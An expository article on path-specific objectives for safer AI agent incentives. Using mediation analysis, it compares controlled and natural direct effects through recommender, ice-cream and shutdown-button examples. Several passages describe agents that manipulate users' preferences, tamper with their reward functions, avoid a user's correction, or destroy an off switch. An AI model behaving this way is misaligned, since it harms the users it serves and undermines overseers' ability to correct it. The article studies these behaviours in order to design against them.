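# Controlled and natural direct effects in path-specific training objectives, and the counterfactual test of intention

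## Causal models, mediators and objectives that ignore a path

A path-specific objective trains an artificial agent on only those consequences of its actions that come about through certain causal paths. AI safety researchers proposed such objectives for cases where an agent could score well by changing something it should leave alone, such as a person's preferences. The idea comes from mediation analysis, the part of statistics that separates the direct effect of a cause from its effect through an intermediate variable, or mediator. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) extended that analysis to models where effects do not simply add up, and most later work on path-specific objectives builds on its definitions.

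The usual example is a content recommender, which picks the posts or videos a user sees next. Its designers want it to find items that suit the user's tastes, and they often measure success in clicks. But a recommender can also get clicks by changing those tastes. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) point out in *Agent Incentives* that an emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict, so a system that maximises clicks may do better by showing posts that stir strong emotions.

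There is good evidence that feeds can change people. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, 2026) reports a 2023 field experiment that randomly assigned active US users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed. The algorithmic feed led users to follow conservative activist accounts, and they kept following them after the algorithm was turned off, though the experiment detected no effect on partisanship. The experiment does not show whether the algorithm's training rewarded that influence, and the proposals below are about what training rewards.

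Specifying which preferences the system should encourage is a difficult remedy, because people disagree about them and the same person may change his mind over time. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) models people whose standards of evaluation can shift under the AI's influence, so that they score the same event differently before and after. It compares eight notions of alignment and finds that each either may permit undesirable influence or is too risk-averse to be practical. Another remedy, proposed in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), is to estimate before deployment how a recommender would shift its users' preferences, and to penalise shifts outside a set the designers regard as safe.

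A path-specific objective scores the recommender as if it could not change the user's tastes. *Reward hacking from a causal perspective* (Ward, Everitt and colleagues) contrasts this with a penalty, which makes the system try to avoid influencing the user, whereas a system with a path-specific objective does not try to influence the user in the first place. The difference matters in practice because a system that loses points whenever the user's preferences change has a reason to stop the user from developing new interests, and a path-specific objective gives it no such reason.

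### Structural causal models and counterfactuals

A structural causal model can give the phrase "as if it could not change the user's tastes" a definite meaning. Its endogenous variables are the ones the model explains, and its exogenous variables are background factors it leaves unexplained. A function determines the value of each endogenous variable from its direct causes and its own background factor, and no variable causes itself, even indirectly. All the randomness in the model comes from the background factors, so their values determine everything else. In the recommender model that Everitt and colleagues use, the posts and a background factor determine the user's opinion, and the posts, the opinion and another background factor determine the clicks.

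An intervention, which Pearl writes as do(X=x), replaces the function for X with the constant x and leaves every other function as it was. A potential response is the value that some other variable takes in the altered model. If Z is the user's opinion, Z(act) is the opinion the user would have if the recommender took the action "act", and Z(refrain) is the opinion the user would have if it refrained. (Most of the papers put the action in a subscript.)

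Counterfactual questions go a step further, because they start from something that has already happened. Hammond, Everitt and colleagues, in *Causality*, illustrate this with a lawn. It rains with probability 30%, the sprinkler runs whenever it does not rain, and the grass turns green if it gets water from either. If someone forces the sprinkler off without looking at the weather, the grass has a 30% chance of turning green. Now suppose that the sprinkler was on and the grass is green. Would the grass have been green with the sprinkler off? The answer takes three steps:

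1. Use the observation to update the background factors. The sprinkler was on, so it did not rain.
2. Intervene to set the sprinkler to off.
3. Work out the grass again. With no rain and no sprinkler, it is not green.

The probability falls from 30% to zero, and the first step accounts for the whole of the difference.

Two causal models can agree about the result of every intervention and still disagree about counterfactuals, as Carey (2024) explains in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*. Suppose a harm occurs half the time whether or not an agent acts. In one model, a hidden coin flip determines whether the harm occurs, and the action has no effect. In another, the coin flip determines whether acting or refraining causes the harm. No experiment on the frequency of harm could distinguish these models. But if the agent acted and the harm occurred, it would have occurred even if the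 agent had refrained in the first model, but not in the second.

Path-specific objectives rely on nested counterfactuals. A nested counterfactual is the value one variable would take if a second were set to what it would have been under a different action. Let U be the utility the agent maximises, here the number of clicks. Then U(refrain, Z(act)) is the number of clicks the recommender would get if it showed ordinary posts to a user who held the opinions that polarising posts would have produced. Nobody can observe this number directly, because it combines two mutually exclusive actions, but it is easy to compute with a causal model. One runs the model with "act" and notes the value of Z, then runs it again with "refrain" and the same background factors, forcing Z to the value from the first run.

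### Influence diagrams and instrumental control incentives

A causal influence diagram shows a causal model that includes an agent. Arrows run from causes to effects. A rectangle marks the agent's decision, a diamond its utility, and rounded nodes everything else. Arrows into the rectangle, often dashed, show what the agent observes before it decides. In the recommender's diagram, the rectangle is the choice of posts and the diamond is clicks. Posts affect clicks both directly and through the user's influenced opinions. The user's original opinions also affect the influenced ones, and the recommender observes a model of those original opinions.

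The decision has no function until the agent supplies a policy, which is a rule, possibly random, that gives an action for each observation the agent might make. The policy makes the diagram an ordinary causal model, so one can compute the expected utility, which is the average of U over the background factors. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected utility.

With these pieces Everitt and colleagues define an instrumental control incentive, which is meant to capture when influence over a variable is a tool for gaining utility. Suppose the agent has observed o. There is an instrumental control incentive on Z if, for every optimal policy,

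E[U(Z(a)) | o] ≠ E[U | o].

The right side is the expected utility of following the optimal policy. The left side is the expected utility when the agent still follows that policy but Z takes the value it would have had under some other action a. In a later post on incentives, Everitt, Fox and colleagues suggest picturing two copies of the decision, one that affects the world only through Z and one that affects it in every other way. If changing the first copy changes the agent's utility, the incentive is present. In Pearl's vocabulary, this is an indirect effect of the decision on utility through Z.

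The diagram alone is often enough to rule out an instrumental control incentive. A diagram with a single decision admits such an incentive on Z if and only if it contains a directed path from the decision, through Z, to utility. Without such a path, either the decision does not affect Z or Z does not affect utility, so substituting a different value Z(a) does not change utility. To prove that such a path is sufficient, Everitt and colleagues construct a model in which each variable on the path copies the one before it. Choosing 1 then yields a utility of 1, but giving Z the value it would have had under the choice 0 reduces utility to 0.

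"Admits" here means only that some model with that structure has the incentive. Even when the path exists, the actual parameter values may cancel the incentive. The criterion also doesn't measure how strong an incentive is.

For the recommender, the criterion covers the influenced opinions and the clicks. It excludes the original opinions because no arrow runs to them from the recommender's decision, even though the recommender would gain if it could set them. The definition also excludes pure side effects. If an action changes a variable that doesn't affect utility, there is no incentive on that variable, however much the change matters to anyone else.

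### Delicate state

An instrumental control incentive is not bad in itself. A recommender with no incentive to influence clicks, for example, would be useless. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) worry only about incentives to control delicate state, their term for a part of the environment that is both subtle and manipulable.

A state is subtle if it is hard to specify a reward for, which can happen for different reasons. There may be no defensible ranking of its possible values, as with political views, or there may be a ranking that the designers cannot be trusted to write down. The reward may be unenforceable because the state is the code that computes the reward, and an agent that alters the code also alters the punishment for doing so. The law may forbid the reward, as it would for an agent that deliberately moved a market price.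 Or the designers may want a division of labour, much as a judge applies the law as it stands and leaves the political consequences to others. A state is manipulable if deliberate action can easily turn it to bad ends.

Removing the incentive makes an agent safe only if the state is also stable, meaning that actions not aimed at the state are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a state to a puzzle box, which comes apart under the right pressure in the right places but not under any amount of fumbling. They also compare it to a prompt that makes a user type out a command before deleting a folder, which guards well against accidents but does not stop an intruder. Path-specific objectives suit settings like these, where accidents are rare and the danger is deliberate action.

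Stability is an empirical matter and hard to establish. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable because people already face many competing influences. The experiment on X gives some reason to doubt this, and in Farquhar and colleagues' own recommender simulation, users' preferences drifted even after the incentive was gone.

### Leaving out a path

A path-specific objective leaves the environment as it is and changes how the agent's actions are scored. The designer picks the arrows to ignore, typically those that lead from the action to the delicate variable, and scores each action by the utility it would produce if its effects travelled only along the remaining arrows. An early version appears in Taylor (2016), *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, which credits the idea to Chris Olah. In Taylor's example, the quantity is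 an AI's reward signal and the channel is the source code of the program that issues the reward. An agent that maximises the signal while ignoring its effect on the code gains nothing by rewriting it.

Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the recommender for clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences, instead of for real clicks. They warn that the model must predict what the original user would click on. If its training data come from people whom earlier posts have already changed, that influence re-enters the reward through the prediction. In Carey's counterfactual version of the proposal, the score is the number of clicks the user would give after viewing inert posts that don't change their preferences. He describes the agent as "imagining that it cannot influence" the delicate variable.

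An objective that ignores a path needs a substitute value for the mediator. Clicks depend on the posts and on the user's opinions, so computing the clicks requires some value for the opinions, even after the designer deletes the arrow from posts to opinions. This substitute, called the imputed value, must not depend on the action under evaluation, even indirectly, because that would reopen the path the designer cut. If the designer enters the value that the action actually produces, the result is the ordinary objective.

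Farquhar and colleagues show the effect in a small example. An agent's goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can barge the person into a river. An agent that maximises ordinary reward barges first, takes the short path and collects 10. Farquhar and colleagues then score the agent with the person's position imputed as "on the path". Under this score, the short path is worth nothing even after barging, so the agent takes the long path for a reward of 1. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent starts its next calculation from that fact and takes the short path. The agent therefore responds to the person's position, which is the delicate variable, but has no incentive to interfere with it.

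### A payoff table

An even smaller example is enough to compare different imputed values. An agent either acts or refrains. The mediator Z is 1 if a harm occurs and 0 if it does not. Acting always causes the harm. If the agent refrains, the harm still occurs with probability q. We compare acting with the baseline policy, which is to refrain. The utility has four values, one for each combination of action and harm.

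Suppose acting means showing polarising posts, the harm is a narrowing of the user's tastes, utility is clicks, and q = 0.2.

| | Z = 0 (no harm) | Z = 1 (harm) |
|---|---|---|
| Act | u(act,0) = 4 | u(act,1) = 10 |
| Refrain | u(refrain,0) = 5 | u(refrain,1) = 7 |

Polarising posts do slightly worse than ordinary ones with a user whose tastes are intact, and a good deal better with a user whose tastes have narrowed. The combination in the top left cell never occurs, because polarising posts always narrow the user's tastes, so its value has to come from a model of the user.

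Pearl defines the total effect of an action as the expected outcome under that action minus the expected outcome under the reference action, with every path open. Here that is

TE = u(act,1) − [q · u(refrain,1) + (1 − q) · u(refrain,0)]

= 10 − [0.2 × 7 + 0.8 × 5] = 10 − 5.4 = 4.6.

An agent that maximises ordinary utility therefore acts. It also has an instrumental control incentive on the harm. If it acts but Z takes the value it would have had if the agent had refrained, its expected utility is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.2, rather than the 10 it actually gets.

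A path-specific objective ignores what the agent gains through the harm, but it still needs a value for Z to score each action. In the table, setting Z to 0 gives acting a score of 4 and refraining a score of 5, so the agent refrains. Setting Z to 1 gives acting 10 and refraining 7, so the agent acts. Both ways of scoring ignore the agent's influence on the harm, but they lead to opposite actions, so the objective must specify which value replaces Z.

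## Setting the harm to a constant

The simplest imputed value is a constant. The designer picks one value of the mediator, such as "no harm", and scores every action as if the mediator had that value no matter what the agent did. Comparing two actions in this way gives a controlled direct effect. In the notation of the payoff table, Pearl's definition is

CDE(z) = E[U(act,z) − U(refrain,z)],

where z is the constant and the expectation averages over the background factors. Each value of z has its own controlled direct effect, so the term is incomplete until someone names the constant. The payoff table has two:

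CDE(0) = 4 − 5 = −1

CDE(1) = 10 − 7 = 3.

These are differences in clicks, and neither depends on q, the probability that the harm occurs anyway if the agent refrains.

A controlled direct effect involves no nested counterfactual, so in principle an experiment can measure it by randomising both the action and the mediator and comparing the average outcomes. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) treats the action and mediator together as a single treatment with four levels, one for each cell of a table like ours. Data from ordinary operation are less useful, because one of the textbook's estimators divides by the probability of each combination, and in our table the combination of polarising posts and intact tastes has probability zero. To learn the value in that cell, someone would have to show polarising posts without narrowing the user's tastes, or rely on a model.

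### When the constant matters

The choice of constant affects the comparison only if the action and the harm interact, meaning that the harm changes how much better or worse one action is than the other. Code acting as A = 1 and refraining as A = 0. The whole payoff table then fits in one line:

U = 5 − A + 2Z + 4AZ.

The term 2Z is what the harm adds to clicks whichever posts the recommender shows. The term 4AZ is the interaction, the extra clicks that come only when polarising posts meet narrowed tastes. Subtracting the value for A = 0 from the value for A = 1 gives

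CDE(z) = −1 + 4z.

According to *A First Course in Causal Inference*, the controlled direct effect in models of this form is the coefficient of the action, plus the interaction coefficient times the constant. Without an interaction, the effect does not depend on the constant.

If polarising posts got 6 clicks instead of 10 from a user with narrowed tastes, the interaction would vanish, and CDE(0) and CDE(1) would both be −1. An agent that maximises ordinary clicks would still act, because acting would yield 6 clicks and refraining 5.4 on average. An agent scored with the harm set to a constant would refrain, whichever constant the designer chose.

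An interaction does not always reverse the sign. If polarising posts got 6.5 clicks from the user with narrowed tastes, CDE(1) would be −0.5, and the agent would refrain under both constants. The constant drops out whenever utility is the sum of one term that depends only on the action and another that depends only on the harm, even if the harm's effect on utility is not linear.

Recommenders are unlikely to satisfy that condition. If narrowed tastes make clicks easier to predict, the recommender benefits from matching posts to those tastes, and that benefit is an interaction between the posts and the tastes. Pearl warns that in nonlinear systems the analyst should choose the constant to represent the policy under study, and the same applies to a designer who will train an agent with that constant.

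### From an effect to a training objective

Turning the controlled direct effect into an objective takes three steps:

1. Choose a value z for the mediator.
2. For each available action a, compute E[U(a,z)]. In a causal model, this means replacing the function for Z with the constant z, setting the action to a, and averaging the resulting utility.
3. Train the agent to choose the action with the highest score.

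These steps don't use the baseline policy. Maximising the controlled direct effect relative to refraining means maximising E[U(a,z)] − E[U(refrain,z)], and the second term is the same for every action. Constants are therefore attractive in practice, because the designer doesn't have to say how a well-behaved agent would act or predict what would follow if it did.

The objective also removes the instrumental control incentive, because once Z is a constant in the calculation, no path runs from the decision through Z to utility. In a task with many steps, the designer has to fix Z at every later step too, or an early action could still raise later scores by changing Z.

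### Frozen preferences and frozen reward functions

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues propose a design of this kind, a recommender that is rewarded for predicted clicks. The constant is a whole profile of the user's original preferences, stored in a separately trained model that stays the same whatever the recommender shows. The recommender still has an incentive to raise predicted clicks, so it looks for posts that suit the profile. To keep the influence of earlier posts out of the model, Everitt and colleagues suggest training it to predict how many clicks each post would get if the user saw it on its own.

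Developers may already be doing something similar without intending to. They commonly train a reward model on people's judgements and then train an agent to maximise the modelled reward. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* points out that, on one interpretation, this optimises the preferences people had when they gave those judgements.

Another design freezes the reward function, the program that an agent could otherwise rewrite to raise its future reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) analyses a remedy called current-reward-function optimisation, which it traces to a 2007 proposal by Jürgen Schmidhuber. At each decision, the agent simulates the future states its plans would lead to and evaluates them all with the current reward function. The evaluation ignores any higher reward that a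 rewritten function might give those states.

In the example, an agent in a grid world pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the program initially rewards rocks. If the agent passes the user's square, the user corrects the program. Other squares let the agent change the reward settings itself. An ordinary agent makes the rewards for both rocks and diamonds positive and collects everything.

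Freezing the reward function stops the agent from switching the settings for gain, but its other behavior depends on how it plans. One version foresees that its later self will follow whatever reward function is then in force. It avoids the user and gathers rocks, because a corrected later self would stop gathering them, which is bad according to today's function. The other version plans as if it will pursue today's function to the end, so it has no reason to avoid the user. It receives the correction and gathers diamonds.

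The difference arises because the reward function affects the score both directly and through later actions, which affect later states. To remove the incentive, the constant has to replace the mediator on both paths. Everitt and colleagues add that the reward function must not affect the world in other ways. For example, if other people can inspect the reward function, an agent might alter it to convince them that the agent will cooperate.

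*MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", does not need an imputed value. It trains each action on an immediate reward and an approval reward, but not on the rewards of later steps. By the same path criterion, the agent has no control incentive over later states, but it still has one over the state that its action immediately produces. The method would therefore not protect a person whom the agent could exploit within a single step.

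### The barging experiment

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt tested a fixed imputed value in the ice-cream example, where the mediator is the position of the person blocking the short path. The agent has three actions:

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long path | Reward 1, episode ends | Reward 1, episode ends |
| Take the short path | Nothing happens | Reward 10, episode ends |
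| Barge | Person ends up in the river, reward 0 | Nothing happens |

The experiment compared a standard agent with two path-specific agents, one of which had a 10% chance of taking a random action at each step. Each agent was also scored as if barging carried an 11-point penalty. None of the agents trained on that penalty, which represents what the designers care about but, by assumption, could not write into the reward.

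| Agent | Behaviour | Expected reward | Expected reward with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Barges, then takes the short path | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific | Takes the long path | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, 10% random actions | Takes the long path unless the person is in the river | 1.43 | 0.9 |

The path-specific score gives the agent no reason to barge and hardly any reason not to. Barging carries no penalty in itself, so a plan to barge and then take the long path also totals 1, as long as delay is not penalized. The published agent went straight for the long path. In a real system, a small penalty for delay or some other incidental feature might break such a tie either way.

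The agent with random actions earns more than 1 because it sometimes barges by accident and then deliberately takes the open short path. Farquhar and colleagues count this as an advantage in many cases. With the penalty included, an agent that never took the short path would do worse, since it would incur the same penalties for accidents and then get only the melted ice cream.

### One constant for all time, or the present state

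This behaviour shows that the agent reads the person's position afresh at each decision and treats it as fixed only for that calculation. If the score always placed the person on the short path, that path would be worth nothing even after an accident, and the agent would walk the long way round although the short path was open. Farquhar and colleagues define their fixed-state method this way, with the mediator set to its value at the time of decision, but in their recommender simulation they set users' preferences to their starting values throughout training. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) allows either choice for reward functions, since its version of the design evaluates simulated states with "the current or initial reward function".

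The two versions agree until the mediator changes. After that, an agent that updates the constant adapts to the change, whoever caused it. This can make its behaviour inconsistent over time. In the grid world, it might push rocks into the goal area for several steps and then, after a correction, push them out to make room for diamonds.

An agent that keeps the original constant is more consistent, but it may serve preferences that the person no longer has. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* calls this "reward lock-in" and illustrates it with a therapy chatbot whose user, Charlie, endorses unhealthy patterns of thought when the developers learn his preferences. A chatbot trained on those preferences may keep encouraging the patterns, even if Charlie would otherwise have come to question them.

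Updating the constant does not always help. In another example from the same work, a system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who originally never wants to see them. Once he becomes a conspiracy theorist, he always wants to see them, though he would return to his original state if the system stopped showing them. If something other than the system turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, a system that keeps his original preferences as its constant will show him no conspiracy theories, and he will recover. A system that updates the constant will adopt his new preferences and keep showing him the theories, so he will remain a conspiracy theorist even though the system has no incentive to control his beliefs.

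So the better version depends on whether the change deserves respect. A user who takes up a new hobby would want the recommender to adapt to it, but a user who has been deceived might not. The causal model doesn't distinguish between these cases.

### Choosing the constant

Nguyen, Schmid and Stuart (2020), in *Clarifying causal mediation analysis for the applied researcher*, suggest using a controlled direct effect when the chosen level of the mediator is desirable for everyone and there is a feasible and ethical way to set it. They imagine a city with a programme that prevents childhood injuries, partly by teaching parents to turn down their water heaters. The city then plans to send technicians to every home to set the heaters to a safe temperature. To learn whether the programme would still prevent injuries, the city needs the controlled direct effect at that temperature, because it plans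 to fix the mediator there.

A designer who scores an agent with the harm set to zero usually doesn't plan to hold it there in practice. The constant exists only in the calculation, and the harm will go on occurring. Zero is still a natural first choice, and in the payoff table it makes the agent refrain. With Z set to 1, the agent instead treats the harm as already done and picks the posts that work best on a user with narrowed tastes. It has no incentive to narrow anyone's tastes, but those posts narrow them anyway.

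Setting the harm to zero can also encourage harmful actions, because it removes the harm's penalties from the score along with its benefits. Suppose a delivery robot earns 10 for driving fast and 8 for driving slowly if it doesn't crash. Driving fast causes a crash half the time, and a crash brings the total to −50. Driving slowly never causes a crash. An ordinary agent drives slowly, since driving fast is worth −20 on average. An agent scored with "no crash" as the constant compares 10 with 8 and drives fast.

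The average of a variable can be a value that the variable never takes. Suppose a user's political opinion is either 0 or 10 on a scale from 0 to 10, with equal probability. The agent can act by showing a centrist essay, which gets one more click than the usual posts if the opinion lies between 3 and 7, and one fewer otherwise. The average opinion is 5, and CDE(5) = 1, so an agent scored with the opinion fixed at 5 shows the essay. But CDE(0) and CDE(10) are both −1, so the essay loses a click with every actual user.

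Setting z to its average is safe if the controlled direct effect is linear in z, because the effect at the average then equals the average of the effects. Otherwise, the designer can average the effects at different values of z. Nguyen and colleagues describe a generalised controlled direct effect that draws the mediator from a chosen distribution, the same one for both actions. With half the weight on 0 and half on 10, the essay scores −1, and the agent does not show it.

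Using a distribution instead of a constant also prepares an agent for more than one possibility. Suppose the mediator is a human's instruction to continue or shut down, and the designer wants the agent not to influence it. If the score always sets the instruction to "continue", the agent gains nothing by keeping its off switch working. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) discuss a path-specific method called causal indifference, which gives the agent no incentive to influence the instruction but makes it prepare for all kinds of instructions. They note that the method still gives the agent no reason to keep the human properly informed.

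Setting the harm to a constant may answer a different question from the one the designer had in mind, even if the constant is a value that does occur. In Pearl's example, a drug causes headaches, patients take aspirin for them, and the aspirin may change how well the drug works. The manufacturer wants to know whether the drug would still be effective without this side effect. Setting every patient's headache to zero would not tell them, because it would also remove headaches that have other causes. Removing only the drug's contribution would leave those other headaches, and the aspirin patients take for them, unchanged.

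The payoff table has the same gap. If the recommender refrains, the user's tastes still narrow one time in five. Setting Z to 0 removes both the narrowing that polarising posts would cause and the narrowing that would have happened without them.

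## Setting the harm to its value under a baseline policy

A designer can close this gap by setting the mediator to the value it would have had under a baseline policy. For the recommender, the baseline is to show only ordinary posts, so the score for polarising posts is the number of clicks they would get from a user whose tastes had developed under ordinary posts. The score then includes the effect of any narrowing of tastes that would have happened anyway and leaves out only the effect of the further narrowing that polarising posts would cause.

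Subtracting what the baseline itself earns gives the natural direct effect:

NDE = E[U(act, Z(refrain))] − E[U(refrain)].

In the payoff table, this is

NDE = (0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 4) − (0.2 × 7 + 0.8 × 5) = 5.2 − 5.4 = −0.2.

The agent refrains, as it does when the designer sets the harm to zero, but the margin has shrunk from 1 click to 0.2.

Averaging the two controlled direct effects, 3 and −1, with weights 0.2 and 0.8 gives the same number. Pearl shows that the natural direct effect is always an average of the controlled direct effects, weighted by the mediator's probabilities under the baseline, if the background factors are independent and nothing confounds the action's effect on the mediator. The designer therefore has to choose a baseline policy instead of a constant, and work out how the mediator would behave under that policy.

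### Pure and total direct effects

Holding the mediator at its value under the action, instead of under the baseline, gives the total direct effect:

TDE = E[U(act)] − E[U(refrain, Z(act))].

Acting always causes the harm in the payoff table, so the total direct effect is 10 − 7 = 3.

The distinction comes from epidemiology. Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, studied how to separate an exposure's direct effect from its effects through an intermediate variable. Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2020), in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, trace the "pure" and "total" direct effects to that work. Pearl later called the pure direct effect "natural". Some papers combine the terms. For example, *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* uses "pure natural" and "total natural" direct effects.

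Each direct effect leaves a different remainder for the path through the harm. The total effect of acting is 4.6 clicks, which splits in two ways:

| Direct effect | Effect through the harm | Total effect |
|---|---|---|
| NDE = −0.2 | E[U(act)] − E[U(act, Z(refrain))] = 4.8 | 4.6 |
| TDE = 3 | E[U(refrain, Z(act))] − E[U(refrain)] = 1.6 | 4.6 |

The two direct effects differ by 3.2 clicks, all of which come from the interaction. Polarising posts get 4 extra clicks from a user with narrowed tastes, and acting raises the probability of narrowed tastes by 0.8. These 3.2 clicks require both the posts and the added harm, so the choice of which path to assign them to is a matter of convention. The natural direct effect assigns them to the path through the harm, and the total direct effect assigns them to the direct path.

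A designer who wants the agent to gain nothing from the harm needs the first convention. An agent that maximised the total direct effect would act and score 3, although the same posts would score −1 if the user's tastes stayed intact. The total direct effect sets the harm to a value that depends on the action, so the agent can still raise its score by causing the harm.

### The aspirin patient and the hiring decision

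Pearl calls the controlled direct effect "prescriptive" and the natural direct effect "descriptive". He illustrates the difference with a patient who takes aspirin if and only if he receives a certain treatment, which works for him only in combination with aspirin. To find the controlled effect, the analyst picks a level of aspirin and asks whether the treatment would help at that level. It would help if the patient took aspirin, so there is a controlled direct effect at that level. To find the natural effect, the analyst keeps aspirin at the level the patient takes when untreated. He takes none, so the treatment fails and the natural direct effect is zero.

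In practice, the treatment cures this man because it leads him to take the aspirin it needs to work. The natural direct effect includes none of this cure, just as it includes none of the 3.2 clicks. To calculate the natural direct effect, the analyst has to know what the patient would do without treatment, which isn't necessary for the controlled direct effect.

Descriptive effects also have practical uses. The drug manufacturer in Pearl's headache example needs the natural direct effect. So does a firm deciding whether to conceal a decision from a competitor, because it wants to know what the decision would achieve without the competitor's reaction. Each plans to switch off a causal path while leaving the variable on it free to change for other reasons. A path-specific objective with a baseline value does the same in the score calculation.

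Pearl models the definition on American employment law. In *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel* (1996), a federal appeals court said that the central question in a discrimination case is whether the employer would have taken the same action if the employee had been of a different race, age, sex or religion "and everything else had been the same". Pearl takes "everything else" to mean the values that the other attributes had before the hypothetical change. If men are the reference group and the mediator is qualifications, the natural direct effect is how much the hiring of men would change if employers treated their applications as though women had sent them. Each man keeps his actual qualifications, which vary from man to man. The natural indirect effect is how much the hiring of men would change if they had the same distribution of qualifications as women.

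### Effects along chosen paths

When there is more than one mediator, the analyst may want to keep some paths through a variable and exclude others. Pearl's path-specific effect does this by changing the inputs to each function in the causal model. Inputs that arrive along permitted arrows take the values that follow from the new action, and all other inputs take the values they would have had under the reference action.

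Suppose posts affect both the user's tastes and the time he spends on the platform. Tastes also affect the time, and tastes and time together determine clicks. To isolate the clicks that polarising posts gain by changing tastes and thereby keeping the user online longer, the analyst computes:

1. the user's tastes, given polarising posts;
2. the time online, given those new tastes but ordinary posts;
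3. the clicks, given that new time but the tastes the user would have had under ordinary posts.

The effect is this number of clicks minus the number under ordinary posts throughout. The calculation uses two values for tastes, a new one to compute time and an old one to compute clicks. Holding either tastes or time constant could not produce this result, because both have to change for the influence to pass along the path.

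A designer who regards tastes as delicate would instead cut only the arrow from posts to tastes, so that tastes keep their baseline value everywhere. The recommender could still get clicks by showing posts that hold the attention of a user with baseline tastes.

### The formal objective

Farquhar and colleagues turn this into a training objective for tasks with many steps. They divide the environment at each step into a robust state S, which the agent may influence freely, and a delicate state Z. Besides the causal model, they define the path-specific objective using a set of permitted arrows, a default action, and a policy for the agent's later actions. For that policy, they use the one the agent currently expects its future self to follow. Fixing it leaves a single decision, so the graphical criterion for instrumental control incentives applies.

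The score of a candidate action is its path-specific effect on utility, relative to the default action. To protect Z, Farquhar and colleagues remove the arrows into Z from present and future actions and from present and future values of S. They remove the arrows from S because an action could otherwise affect Z by changing S.

Their first proposition gives the result in a simple form. Write "default" for the default action. The path-specific effect of an action a is then

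U(a, Z(default)) − U(default),

with the same background factors in both terms. The second term is the same for every candidate, so the agent can ignore it and maximise U(a, Z(default)). On average, this is the same as maximising the natural direct effect relative to the default. In the payoff table, acting scores 5.2 and refraining scores 5.4. The score for refraining equals the clicks it would really get, because the imputed value is the one that refraining really produces. Setting the harm to zero gives refraining a score of 5, which is too low.

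The incentive over Z disappears for the same reason as when Z is set to a constant. The trained agent behaves like an ordinary utility maximiser in an altered world where Z develops as it would after the default action, whatever the agent does. In that world, no directed path runs from the decision to Z.

### Three sources for the imputed value

Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to choose the value in practice:

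| Scheme | Imputed value of Z | What the designer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | A draw from how Z would develop under a trusted policy, starting from the present state | A simulation of the whole system |
| State baseline | A draw from a rule for how Z changes, given the present state | Knowledge of how Z tends to change |
| Fixed state | The present value of Z | A record of Z, and reason to expect little change |

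They regard the policy baseline as the most principled of these, and only it directly follows the definition of a natural direct effect. A state baseline is closer to a natural direct effect if its rule describes how Z would develop under some acceptable policy. If the designer makes the rule up, the scheme is closer to a generalised controlled direct effect, in which the mediator comes from a chosen distribution. A fixed state is a constant, so it corresponds to a controlled direct effect. It agrees with the policy baseline only when Z would not have changed under the baseline policy.

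Their recommender simulation compared all three, with users' preferences as the delicate state. The policy baseline used the preferences that users would have developed under a recommender that picked topics at random. The state baseline assumed that each user's preference for their favourite topic grew slightly at every step, and the fixed state kept the starting preferences. All three slowed the drift in preferences by similar amounts compared with ordinary training, though the policy baseline did marginally better. None meaningfully reduced accuracy, and each added less than 15% to the training time. The choice would matter more for a mediator that changes a lot under the baseline.

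### The agent's own policy as the baseline

Some designs take the baseline from the agent itself. Taylor's proposal in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* uses two draws. An action A, drawn from the agent's policy d, determines the channel B that the agent should ignore. A second action A′, drawn from a candidate policy d′, then determines the outcome C together with that B:

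v_d(d′) = E[U(C)], with B caused by A, and C caused by A′ and B.

The policy d is optimal if no candidate d′ has a higher v_d than d itself. The imputed value thus depends on the policy the agent ends up with, so an optimal policy is a fixed point, much like an equilibrium in game theory. Taylor proves that one always exists, though the agent may have to randomise.

*Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* uses the example of a game in which the channel is a shutdown button. The utility function rewards making paperclips if nobody presses the button and shutting down if somebody does.

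| Action | Button pressed as a result? | Utility if pressed | Utility if not pressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down immediately | No | 10 | 0 |
| Press the button, then shut down | Yes | 5 | 0 |
| Produce 10 paperclips | Yes | 0 | 10 |
| Destroy the button, produce 9 paperclips | No | 0 | 9 |

No single action is optimal. If the agent always shuts down, the button stays unpressed, so it would do better to make 10 paperclips. If it always makes 10 paperclips, someone presses the button, so it would do better to shut down. The solution is to do each half the time. The imputed button is then pressed with probability 0.5, so these two actions score 5 each, while destroying the button scores 4.5 and pressing it scores 2.5. The agent leaves the button alone, as intended, but its real utility is always zero because someone presses the button whenever it makes paperclips and nobody does when it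 shuts down.

The second draw can also discard useful information. A commenter on the post imagines that a fair coin toss decides whether someone will press the button, and that the agent sees the result before making either a paperclip or a staple. Paperclips are valuable only if the button is pressed and staples only if it isn't, so the agent should choose based on the toss it saw. But the button's imputed value comes from a fresh toss, so the agent always makes whichever product is worth more. A nested counterfactual avoids this because it keeps the background factors of the actual case, including the coin. Farquhar and colleagues' policy baseline also avoids it if the coin is part of the present state from which the baseline starts.

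Decoupled approval has a similar structure. Uesato and colleagues proposed it in 2020 for agents that could tamper with the mechanism that produces their reward. As Farquhar and colleagues describe it, the agent takes one action and receives a reward for another, drawn separately from the same policy. If the action it takes corrupts the mechanism, the inflated reward is credited to the other action, whatever it is, so tampering is not favored over other actions.

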